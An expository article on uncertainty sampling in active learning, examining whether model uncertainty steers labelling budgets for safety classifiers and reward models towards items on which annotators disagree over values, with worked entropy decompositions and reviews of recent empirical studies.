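# Uncertainty sampling and contested value questions: who labels the items a model is unsure about

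## Active learning, labels and annotators

Active learning is a family of machine-learning methods for deciding which examples people should label. Most classifiers learn from items that someone has already sorted into classes, such as emails marked as spam or scans marked as healthy. Labels cost money while unlabelled items are usually plentiful, so a developer with a million items and a budget for 10,000 labels has to choose which to label. Active learning uses the model trained so far to guide that choice. The best-known version, uncertainty sampling, selects the items whose labels the model predicts least confidently.

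Annotators are the people who supply labels, and the annotator pool is the set of people a developer can ask for them. Textbook active learning treats annotators as interchangeable. This does little harm for telling cats from dogs, but it may do more for labeling a joke about a religion, where two careful annotators may disagree because they hold different values. A value question is an item whose label depends on moral or political values, and not only on facts, wording or taste.

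Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants a second model, a safety classifier, that reads each reply and predicts whether it is unsafe.

### The loop

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced uncertainty sampling to deal with rare classes. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a class and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the class at all. Unsafe replies pose the same problem, since most of what a chatbot produces is harmless. Applied to the safety classifier, their procedure runs like this:

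1. Train a first classifier on a small set of labelled replies.
2. Run it on every unlabelled reply and score each one with an acquisition function, a formula that gives high scores to the replies most worth labelling.
3. Send the highest-scoring replies to annotators (the "query").
4. Add the new labels to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2 until the money runs out or the classifier is good enough.

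Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on Associated Press headlines in ten categories. They started from three examples of a category and ran 249 rounds of four labels each. For some categories, random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels to do as well. But no annotator took part, because the experimenters took each label from a keyword that the news agency had attached to the story. An obituary of James Bond the ornithologist therefore counted under "bonds". The well-known saving in labels comes from a task in which the label could not depend on who was asked.

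Google's safety classifier ShieldGemma is a real case of the running example. *ShieldGemma* (2024) started with about 134,000 prompts and replies, most of them written by a language model. The team grouped similar texts into clusters, used an earlier model to estimate the probability that each text broke the safety policy, and favoured texts with an estimate near 0.5. They drew from each cluster in turn to limit near-duplicates. They also kept a tenth of the confidently scored texts, in case the model was wrong about them. Half of the 15,000 remaining texts were chatbot replies. Three annotators labelled each text, and the majority's choice became its label. The 4,500 test texts came through the same process, so the team also judged the finished classifier against the majority labels of three annotators.

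### Scoring uncertainty

Let the classifier choose among three labels, and write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for its predicted probabilities from largest to smallest. Three scores are in common use:

- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. A higher score means more uncertainty.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. Here a *lower* score means more uncertainty.
- Predictive entropy: −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits. It is highest when all labels look equally likely.

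In query-by-committee, the developer instead trains several models on the same labelled data and queries the items on which they disagree. Vote entropy, one measure of this disagreement, applies the entropy formula to the share of committee votes each label receives. The table shows scores for three replies under all four methods, using invented probabilities averaged over a committee of three models.

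| Reply | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a religion | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Advice on a five-day fast | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0 |

Least confidence and entropy rank the fasting advice first, while margin ranks the joke first. The committee's scores depend on the individual models' predictions, not just their averages. For the fasting advice, the three models predict (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), (0.32, 0.58, 0.10) and (0.32, 0.10, 0.58), so each votes for a different label. For the joke, all three produce the same near-even split and vote "safe", which gives a vote entropy of zero. A single model's entropy cannot distinguish disagreement between models, which more labels might resolve,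 from a near-even split that all the models share.

With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the first three scores always select the same reply, the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. ShieldGemma uses this rule.

Query-by-committee also has a theoretical guarantee that error falls exponentially with the number of queries. Lewis and Gale noted that the proof assumes that the data are noise-free and that a perfect classifier exists, and they doubted both assumptions for real tasks.

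### Three assumptions

In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) identify three assumptions behind the standard active learning loop: every item has a single true label, the annotator (called an "oracle" in the literature) supplies that label without noise, and every item costs the same to label.

Whether value questions have a single true label is disputed. Someone who thinks that moral questions have right answers can keep the assumption of a true label, but must then give up the assumption that annotators are noiseless, because people who contradict each other cannot all be right, and there is no agreed test for which of them is. Either way, the developer gets one annotator's answer, and a different annotator might have given another.

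The assumption that every item costs the same to label also fails, though Gruber and colleagues do not regard it as strictly essential. One annotator is enough for the soup recipe, but it takes several to discover that a reply is contested, meaning that careful annotators label it differently. Gruber and colleagues point out that the usual acquisition functions don't account for labelling the same item more than once. They would also add a step to the loop in which the developer chooses the annotator as well as the item.

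Some disagreements are mistakes, because annotators also misread and misclick. Gruber and colleagues insist on separating plausible variation from annotation error, meaning a label that the annotator would withdraw on reflection.

### Hard labels, soft labels and comparisons

Several annotators' judgments of a reply can be turned into training data in different ways. If ten people read the joke and six mark it unsafe, a hard label keeps only the majority answer, "unsafe", while a soft label keeps the shares, 0.6 and 0.4. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the label and p the prediction, and it is smallest when p equals q. Training on the soft label therefore pulls the predicted probability of "unsafe" towards 0.6, while training on the hard label pulls it towards 1 and ignores the four dissenting votes. Gruber and colleagues describe another option, a label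 that is a distribution over possible shares and so also records how certain the 0.6 is.

Majority voting remains common. For the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025), 12 annotators supplied at least three judgements per item, and the majority determined a single safe-or-unsafe label for each conversation. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, was instead trained on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category. The paper omits agreement statistics because these presuppose one correct label. Evaluation still required hard labels, and the threshold was set at 60%. A text that 55% of annotators flag would be unsafe under majority voting and safe under that rule. Soft labels also depend on who the annotators are, since a label of 0.6 from ten annotators records only the share of those ten people who chose the category.

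Much of the feedback behind chatbots takes another form. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r and so predicts which reply people will prefer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a statistical survey of the field:

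P(a preferred to b, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

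Liu, Shi and Sun stress that the formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. If 60% of annotators choose reply a, the fitted lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether all annotators are nearly indifferent and waver, or 60% firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b.

Active selection also applies easily to comparisons. The survey's formula for how much information a comparison gives about the reward model includes the factor P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when the model predicts an even split and drops to 0.09 when it predicts a 90–10 split. Other things equal, a developer who selects for information will pick the pairs that the model predicts will divide annotators most evenly.

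### Where developers use it now

The clearest recent cases come from safety classifiers. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a tenth of an existing dataset of users' prompts, not chatbot replies. From the remainder, they kept the prompts whose predicted probability of harm, averaged across the models, was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students, aged roughly 20 to 25, labelled these prompts. The researchers divided the uncertain range into six slices and assigned one to each student, so a prompt's score largely determined who judged it. Only 225 of the 1,275 prompts were labelled by more than one person. Agreement on those was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

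The students' labels contradicted the dataset's original safe-or-harmful label on 27.5% of prompts. Some of these changes probably corrected mistakes, since a classifier trained on the new labels did slightly better on held-out data (an F1 score of 0.811 against 0.800). The comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement reflects the personal views of these six students.

*AICompanionBench* (2026), a test set of conversations with companion chatbots, used a method close to query-by-committee. Six language models judged 8,666 conversations, and the 1,595 that exactly four of them classified as unsafe went to manual review because the split signalled uncertainty. One trained annotator gave the conversations their initial human labels.

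In reward modelling, people increasingly share the labelling with language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, searched over eight rounds for new comparisons similar to those their reward model got wrong or scored with low confidence. They added up to eight similar pairs for each pair the model misjudged, and one for each pair it judged correctly with 90% confidence. Human annotators verified a "gold" set, and language models guided by it labelled the rest. At Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label everything first and sent people only the pairs it had probably got wrong. They report matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. They measured this against the human labels already in the datasets, so a pair on which people differ still counted as having one right answer.

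*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten papers on the idea from 2023 to 2025, but uncertainty may not be the right criterion for selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing pairs for a language-model judge to label. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised a fine-tuned model's average benchmark score by 0.016, while random pairs raised it by 0.046 and pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised it by at least 0.12. For training reward models, uncertain and random pairs performed about equally well.

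*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found negligible gains over random selection in DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and its method took about 20 times as long per cycle. The method selects the prompts on which the model's replies vary most, then picks pairs of replies with a large reward gap, so it is a less direct test of selecting by uncertainty about the label. Language models or reward models supplied the labels in both studies, so neither result shows what happens when human annotators disagree. The results suggest that uncertainty sampling matters most in safety classification and targeted human review, and less in preference training in general.

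### The claim, in three links

Together, these practices suggest that uncertainty sampling may leave disputed moral and political questions to whichever annotators happen to be in the pool.

1. Uncertain items are often contested. Careful annotators differ on them more often than on items drawn at random.
2. Contested items often turn on values, and not merely on slips, vague instructions or unclear wording.
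3. On those items the annotator pool decides the label, so that a different pool would have returned a different one.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes disagreement over chatbot safety labels to mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. Its examples come from language models acting as annotators. One ambiguous item is a reply explaining how to make a floor slippery, and disagreement over it is hard to attribute to different moral outlooks.

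The proportions at each link also multiply. If 60% of queried replies are contested, half of those disputes are about values, and a different annotator pool would flip the label in half of the value disputes, then 15% of the purchased labels depend on who was asked. If only 10% of randomly chosen replies were contested and the other proportions stayed the same, the figure would be 2.5%, so uncertainty sampling would add 12.5 percentage points.

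## Why contested items score as uncertain

A classifier can give a reply a 50% chance of being unsafe because its training set holds too few similar replies, or because it holds plenty but annotators split evenly on them. Predictive entropy is 1 bit, its maximum, in both cases.

### Splitting the entropy

Comparing several models separates the two cases. Suppose a developer trains M classifiers on the same labels from different random starting points, and treats them as a sample of the models that the data leave plausible. For a given reply, write pₘ(k) for the probability that model m gives to label k, and p̄(k) for the average of these over all M models. With H(p) standing for the entropy of a prediction p, the entropy of the average prediction is

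H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ p̄(k).

Now replace log₂ p̄(k) with log₂ pₘ(k) − log₂[pₘ(k)/p̄(k)]. The sum falls into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂[pₘ(k)/p̄(k)].

The first term, usually called aleatoric or irreducible uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The second, called epistemic or reducible uncertainty, measures how far those predictions lie from their average, and is zero only when all the models agree. The names reflect the idea that new labels rule out some of the models. Once the remaining models agree, the second term is zero, and further labels will not remove whatever entropy is left in their predictions.

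Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at this split while looking for the item whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. That reduction is hard to compute directly, but it equals the second term, which can be computed using only the entropies of predicted labels. They proposed selecting items by that term alone.

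### Two items with the same score

Suppose item A is the joke about a religion, after the classifier has trained on many similar jokes. Every plausible model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5. Suppose item B is a reply containing a drug's street name that never appears in the training set. Annotators who know the name nearly always agree on the label, but half of the plausible models give "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05.

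| Item | Total entropy | Irreducible part | Reducible part | Total after one label | Total after two matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: joke about a religion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: unfamiliar street name | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

For B, each model's own entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, and disagreement between the models makes up the remaining 0.71. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. If an annotator marks B unsafe, that label was 19 times as likely under the models predicting 0.95. Those models now carry 95% of the weight, and the average prediction rises to 0.905. A second matching label brings B's entropy almost down to its minimum of 0.29 bits. The same labels on A leave its entropy unchanged, because every model gave them the same probability and so none gains weight.

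Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the two situations to asking several doctors for a diagnosis. In the first, every doctor is too unsure to give one. In the second, the doctors give confident diagnoses that contradict each other.

In the usual loop, a labelled reply leaves the pool, so the same joke never comes up twice, but other jokes remain. Suppose the pool contains a thousand replies like A and a thousand like B, and that 20 labels are enough to settle what the street name means. Uncertainty sampling at first draws on both groups equally. After 20 labels from each group, the replies with the street name have dropped down the ranking, and the remaining 460 labels in a budget of 500 all go to jokes.

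Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations of this behaviour, in which selection by entropy repeatedly picks items from regions where the labels themselves are noisy. A developer can reduce this effect by drawing from different clusters of text in turn, as ShieldGemma's team did, but within a cluster of jokes, the method still selects the most evenly disputed ones first.

### What the training labels do

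The classifier can learn that jokes like A divide people only if its training labels reflect that disagreement. Soft labels show it explicitly, and individual labels show it across many items. If each of 100 similar jokes is labeled by one annotator and 60 are labeled unsafe, the best single estimate of the probability that such a joke is labeled unsafe is 0.6. The basic loop, with one label per item, therefore makes contested items score as uncertain even when no one records disagreement.

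Majority voting instead makes the classifier more confident, by an amount that depends on the size of the panel. The table assumes that annotators answer independently and that the classifier cannot distinguish between the jokes. Each cell gives the probability of "unsafe" that the classifier would learn, with its entropy in bits.

| Share of annotators choosing "unsafe" | Soft or individual labels | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
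|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) |
| 60% | 0.60 (0.97) | 0.65 (0.94) | 0.75 (0.81) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| 80% | 0.80 (0.72) | 0.90 (0.48) | 0.99 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.00) |

When a large panel labels jokes by majority vote, a 60–40 split becomes near certainty, so uncertainty sampling passes over those jokes. A panel of three, like ShieldGemma's, barely changes the split. An even split stays even with a panel of any size, because the majority is equally likely to go either way. However, a large network can memorise the hard label of each training joke, and may then be somewhat overconfident about new jokes too.

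Results are mixed on whether training on annotator disagreement helps a model's estimate of irreducible uncertainty track that disagreement. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the estimate had a correlation of 0.785 with annotator disagreement when the training data included disagreement labels, and 0.523 without any annotator labels. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, tested this on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions. Their main method's estimate tracked disagreement slightly better after training on majority labels (0.556) than on soft labels (0.489). Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the majority labels probably kept much of the disagreement. The correlations are also across just 23 emotions, not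 individual comments, and their confidence intervals run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Irreducible, given what?

Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and more sales records will not change that. Adding the location explains many of the differences, so the uncertainty was irreducible only for a model without it.

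For contested items, the missing input is the annotator. Let x be the item, Y the label it receives, and W the annotator who gives it, drawn at random from the pool. Then

H(Y | x) = H(Y | x, W) + I(Y; W | x).

The left side, H(Y | x), is the entropy of the label for someone who knows only the item. H(Y | x, W) is the average entropy that remains once they also know who is answering, and I(Y; W | x) is the information the annotator's identity provides about the label. The algebra is the same as before, with annotators in place of models.

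Suppose half of the annotators mark jokes like A unsafe 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. The total uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing who the annotator is would remove 0.53 bits and leave 0.47. If every annotator had a fixed opinion and the pool were still evenly split, knowing the annotator would remove the whole bit. If every annotator marked the jokes unsafe half the time, it would remove none. A classifier that sees only the text predicts 0.5 in all three situations. An annotator's age or political party can provide at most as much information about the label as their identity, and often provides far less.

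Even if the classifier can predict a disagreement, the developer still has to choose whose answer it should follow, because no annotator is present when it screens a live reply.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an essay published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies the same point to chatbots. A vague question leaves uncertainty that looks irreducible until the chatbot asks a follow-up. The essay draws on the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the choice between the two labels depends on which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

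Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this. In the simplest version, all training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the label in a second region, where the model must predict. The standard formula classes all of the model's uncertainty there as reducible, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. Yet no amount of data from the first region reveals the bit, while one label from the second does. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data a developer can collect.

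Similarly, if all the annotators come from one town, more of their labels may reveal little about how people elsewhere judge the joke, while a few labels from elsewhere could reveal a good deal.

Young expects the objection that practitioners never took the definition literally and mean only that *some* data could reduce the uncertainty. Young replies that their systems implement the literal definition, because active-learning loops respond to high reducible uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. That seems right for the loops described so far, which select items from a fixed pool.

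### Disputes over the measure

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the second term measures conflict, not ignorance. Suppose a learner has no information about a reply and treats every probability of "unsafe" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The formula counts 0.28 bits of its uncertainty as reducible and 0.72 as irreducible, though one would expect all of it to be reducible. A second learner has more information, having narrowed the options to "certainly safe" and "certainly unsafe", yet its reducible part is the full 1 bit. The model's uncertainty about Item B is a milder version of the second learner's.

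In response, the ICLR Blogposts essay distinguishes two defensible ideas of ignorance, one based on how many models remain plausible and the other on how much they disagree. There is a stronger case for using disagreement to choose what to label, because a single label removes all of the second learner's uncertainty but reduces the ignorant learner's only from 1 bit to 0.92.

Wimmer and colleagues also argue that the reducible and irreducible parts are not independent. The estimate of the irreducible part is an average over the models that are plausible given the training data, so it is poor when there is little data. When they trained image classifiers on growing shares of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the estimate started high and then fell, although the noise in the images had not changed. A high estimate early in active learning is therefore weak evidence that people disagree.

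Other researchers keep the split but change the measure. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives both terms from a model's expected loss, with entropy as one special case. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, likewise build a family of splits from different loss functions and argue that the best choice depends on the task. Under the Brier loss, which squares the errors in the predicted probabilities, A and B both have a total of 0.5. A's total is all irreducible, while B's is 0.095 irreducible and 0.405 reducible. A and B still tie because the total in each of these splits depends only on the average prediction. Uncertainty sampling would therefore still fail to distinguish them if another measure of total uncertainty replaced entropy.

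### Disputes over the estimates

A developer who wants to use the split has to estimate it, and the estimates often fail to separate the two parts. According to the ICLR Blogposts essay, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two parts. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that both parts also rise with annotator disagreement on photographs of faces.

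Some correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that they have failed, since unfamiliar topics may also be disputed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) relays an argument by de Jong and colleagues that a better test is whether each estimate is unrelated to what the other is supposed to measure. The results of that test depend heavily on how the model was built. The reducible estimate had a correlation of 0.312 with true irreducible uncertainty in a model trained from scratch, and 0.985 in one fine-tuned from a pretrained model. The second figure is more worrying for developers of safety classifiers, who usually fine-tune pretrained language models. Contested items contain real ambiguity, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a related finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators do little better than chance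 on such data.

Small ensembles also distort the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that with few models, some combinations of the two cannot occur. If five models are each certain, the smallest possible disagreement is one against four, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.72 bits. For the total to fall between zero and 0.72 bits, at least one model must make an uncertain prediction, and that uncertainty counts as irreducible. By their formula for two labels, a total of 0.3 bits must include at least 0.17 bits of irreducible uncertainty, regardless of the true amount. Larger ensembles rule out fewer combinations. The affected cases are confident predictions, so the distortion matters little for an item like A.

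Disagreement between models can also disappear while reducible uncertainty remains. For example, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem whose true reducible uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. The ensemble's estimate of it fell to about 0.0005 bits because training drove all eight networks to the same hedged prediction.

A flaw that all the models share has a similar effect. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that the usual methods leave out this kind of error, which statisticians call bias. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods on problems whose outcomes they had generated, so they knew the true uncertainty. Two methods came fairly close to it, but most missed the bias. The tests involved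 predicting numbers from tables, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to text, but the problem surely can. If every plausible classifier is too crude to tell satire from abuse, all of them may predict 0.5 for replies that annotators agree on, and those replies then look just like item A.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that both terms in the formula are only estimates of what unlimited data would leave behind, and that they can be far off even in simple problems with exact calculations. In the setups they studied, the disagreement term predicted the long-run fall in uncertainty less well than plain entropy did, yet it picked more useful items to label. They suggest it is better at tracking what the next label will reveal about the model's parameters.

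Calibration on held-out labels can correct some of these errors. The method of Heiss and colleagues uses one constant to adjust how confident each model is and another to scale the differences between models. Setting both together reduced prediction loss on text classification by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. This makes the combined prediction more accurate, but does not guarantee that the irreducible part of the uncertainty matches human disagreement.

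A classifier in effect sorts items into groups and treats every item in a group alike. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which the irreducible part of the classifier's uncertainty equals the real entropy of each item's labels, averaged over the group, and the reducible part reflects real differences between the items.

With only one label per reply, a developer cannot tell whether a classifier is uncertain because annotators disagree or because it has not learned to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. In a group of replies that the classifier cannot tell apart, annotators may split evenly on every reply, or half the replies may be plainly safe and half plainly unsafe. About half the labels will be "safe" and half "unsafe" in both cases. With labels from two annotators per reply, the developer can distinguish the cases, because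 the annotators will agree on all of the plain replies but on only about half of the evenly split ones.

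## Whether model uncertainty finds the items people dispute

When several annotators have labelled every item in a dataset, a researcher can check whether a model is uncertain about the same items the annotators disagreed on. Two measures of the match are precision, the share of uncertain items that annotators disagreed on, and recall, the share of items annotators disagreed on that the model is uncertain about.

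Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are contested, and that the safety classifier is uncertain about 20 replies, 18 of them contested. Precision is then 90% (18 of 20) and recall is 18% (18 of 100). If the developer buys labels only for the uncertain replies, almost every label could depend on who gives it, and 82 contested replies never reach an annotator. The claim that uncertainty sampling steers the budget towards disputed items depends on precision and on how far it exceeds the base rate, the share of contested items in the whole pool, which here is 10%. Recall matters more to a developer who relies on uncertainty to bring disputed replies to human attention.

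### Faces and objects

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) provides counts for comparing disagreement among models with disagreement among human annotators. The study used two image datasets. In FER+, up to ten annotators sorted each photograph of a face into one of eight expressions. In CIFAR-10H, 51 annotators sorted each small picture into one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers from three model families on a single label per image, which for FER+ was the annotators' majority choice. They then identified the test images for which the eight models did not all predict the same label, and those for which the annotators did not all choose the same label.

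| | FER+ (faces) | CIFAR-10H (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: images that divided annotators | 72% | 64% |
| Precision: of images that split the models, share that divided annotators | 88% | 85% |
| Recall: of images that divided annotators, share that split the models | 53.5% | 21.6% |
| Of images on which annotators agreed, share that split the models | 18.6% | 7.2% |

Singh and Pakrashi conclude that model uncertainty largely fails to track human disagreement, and their recall figures support this. On CIFAR-10H, the models were unanimous on nearly four in five of the images that people disagreed about. Precision was much higher, but a random draw of images would already have scored 72% and 64%. Choosing the images that the models disagreed about raised the contested share by 16 percentage points for faces and 20 for objects.

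An image also counts as divided if just one annotator dissents. If each of CIFAR-10H's 51 annotators mislabeled a random 2% of the images, then 1 − 0.98⁵¹, or 64%, of the images would have at least one stray label, which happens to be the actual share of divided images. Random mistakes don't explain all the disagreement, since the second most common label is often a look-alike (a dog for a cat, a horse for a deer), but almost everybody probably agrees on many of the divided images. With FER+'s ten annotators, the same error rate would divide only 18% of the images, so most of the disagreement about faces must have another source.

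A graded measure of disagreement avoids this problem. Singh and Pakrashi calculated the entropy of the annotators' votes on each image, scaled from 0 to 1, and compared how this measure and each model's uncertainty ranked the images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for objects and from 0.41 to 0.55 for faces. Averaging the predictive entropy of all eight models gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.57, only slightly higher than the best single model's.

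Correlations of this size can still affect which images a developer pays to label. The models' average confidence was above 0.95 on 49% of the faces and 84% of the objects. The annotators' vote entropy averaged 0.156 on those faces, compared with 0.247 on all faces, and 0.057 on those objects, compared with 0.075 on all objects. It must therefore have averaged about 0.33 on the remaining faces and 0.17 on the remaining objects. A developer who sent only the remaining images for labelling would be choosing images two to three times as disputed as the ones left out. Singh and Pakrashi stress that annotators still disagree about some images above the threshold, where an automatic system would decide without asking anyone.

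An early test on text gave similar correlations. In *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing*, Brew, Greene and Cunningham used economic news articles with more than ten annotations each. Classifier uncertainty had a rank correlation with annotator disagreement of about 0.6 on whether an article was relevant and 0.32 on whether it was positive or negative. To estimate how high these correlations could reasonably go, they split the annotators into two random groups and had each group's consensus rank the articles. The two rankings correlated at 0.74 for relevance and 0.82 for sentiment. By that standard the classifiers did fairly well on relevance and badly on sentiment, which Brew and colleagues partly blame on classifiers that used only which words an article contained.

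They also compared how useful the two rankings were for training. The sentiment classifier improved fastest when trained on the articles it was least certain about, and also when trained on those annotators agreed on most. These results would be hard to reconcile if the uncertain articles had mostly been the disputed ones.

### Language models on political texts

The most favourable evidence comes from recent language models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science papers, on subjects such as taxes, gun control and moral rhetoric. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and the three authors themselves labelled 100 texts per task, working from the same written instructions.

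The measure of disagreement among the models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks where annotators agreed more overall, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that the annotators labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Even the higher averages are modest, since two dissenting models out of 13 would give 0.26.

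Nakamura and colleagues present this as proof that models and people struggle with the same texts, while Singh and Pakrashi reach nearly the opposite conclusion about images. Their results are similar, though. Disagreement among the language models was about three times as high on texts that divided people as on texts that did not, and the image classifiers split about three times as often on images that divided people (53.5% against 18.6% for faces, 21.6% against 7.2% for objects). The two studies use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. A threefold difference can help reviewers choose which texts to check, but they could still miss most of the contested ones.

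A further experiment comes closest to uncertainty sampling, because it used the models' disagreement to select texts before measuring how much people disagreed about them. For each task, Nakamura and colleagues picked the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, then gave all 20 to crowd workers, 165 in total. On the same scale from 0 to 0.5, disagreement among the crowd workers was 0.14 higher for the texts on which the models agreed least.

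A committee of 13 models from different companies is an expensive way to measure uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs of a single model can also reveal ambiguity, with varying success. They attribute the shared disagreement to unclear texts and instructions, so their results support the claim that uncertain items are often contested, but do not show that values are the reason.

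### Hate speech and offence

Content moderation is closer to the safety classifier's task. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of comments that annotators had graded for hate speech, unacceptability, offensiveness or violence. They report that the models' uncertainty rose with annotator disagreement. The link was strongest for offensiveness, where each comment had about 32 annotators, and consistently weak for violence, where each had about six. Six annotators give only a rough measure of disagreement, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the unacceptability dataset also had about six annotators per comment and showed a stronger link.

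These correlations cover only the comments to which a model gave a label that no annotator had chosen. On those comments, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Uncertainty sampling cannot catch such cases, because the acquisition function scores a confident prediction the same whether everyone would accept it or reject it.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, asked two 8-billion-parameter language models to label posts as offensive or not and to state their confidence. They converted each answer into a probability of "offensive" and compared it with the share of five annotators who chose that label. Without any training, the correlation was 0.50 for one model and 0.58 for the other. It rose to 0.72 and 0.75 after training that included the annotators' disagreement.

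Those figures look better than the ones for images, but they measure something easier, because a model can get a high correlation largely by predicting the majority label correctly. If the share of annotators choosing "offensive" were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a classifier that always gave the majority label with complete confidence would have a correlation of 0.87, even though its confidence contained no information about disagreement. The distribution of the stated probabilities is more informative. After ordinary training on majority labels, the probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 even when annotators were substantially divided. The training method used by Lu and colleagues moved more of them into the middle.

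*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports similar overconfidence on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowd workers marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal. On 43% of the test posts where the workers disagreed, they chose only "hateful" or "offensive". When a classifier trained on majority labels got one of these borderline posts wrong, its average confidence was 0.71, where 0.33 would be a guess. Training on soft labels lowered that to 0.65. Giving each of 106 annotators a separate output and averaging the outputs lowered it to 0.50, though averaging outputs that differ lowers confidence more or less automatically.

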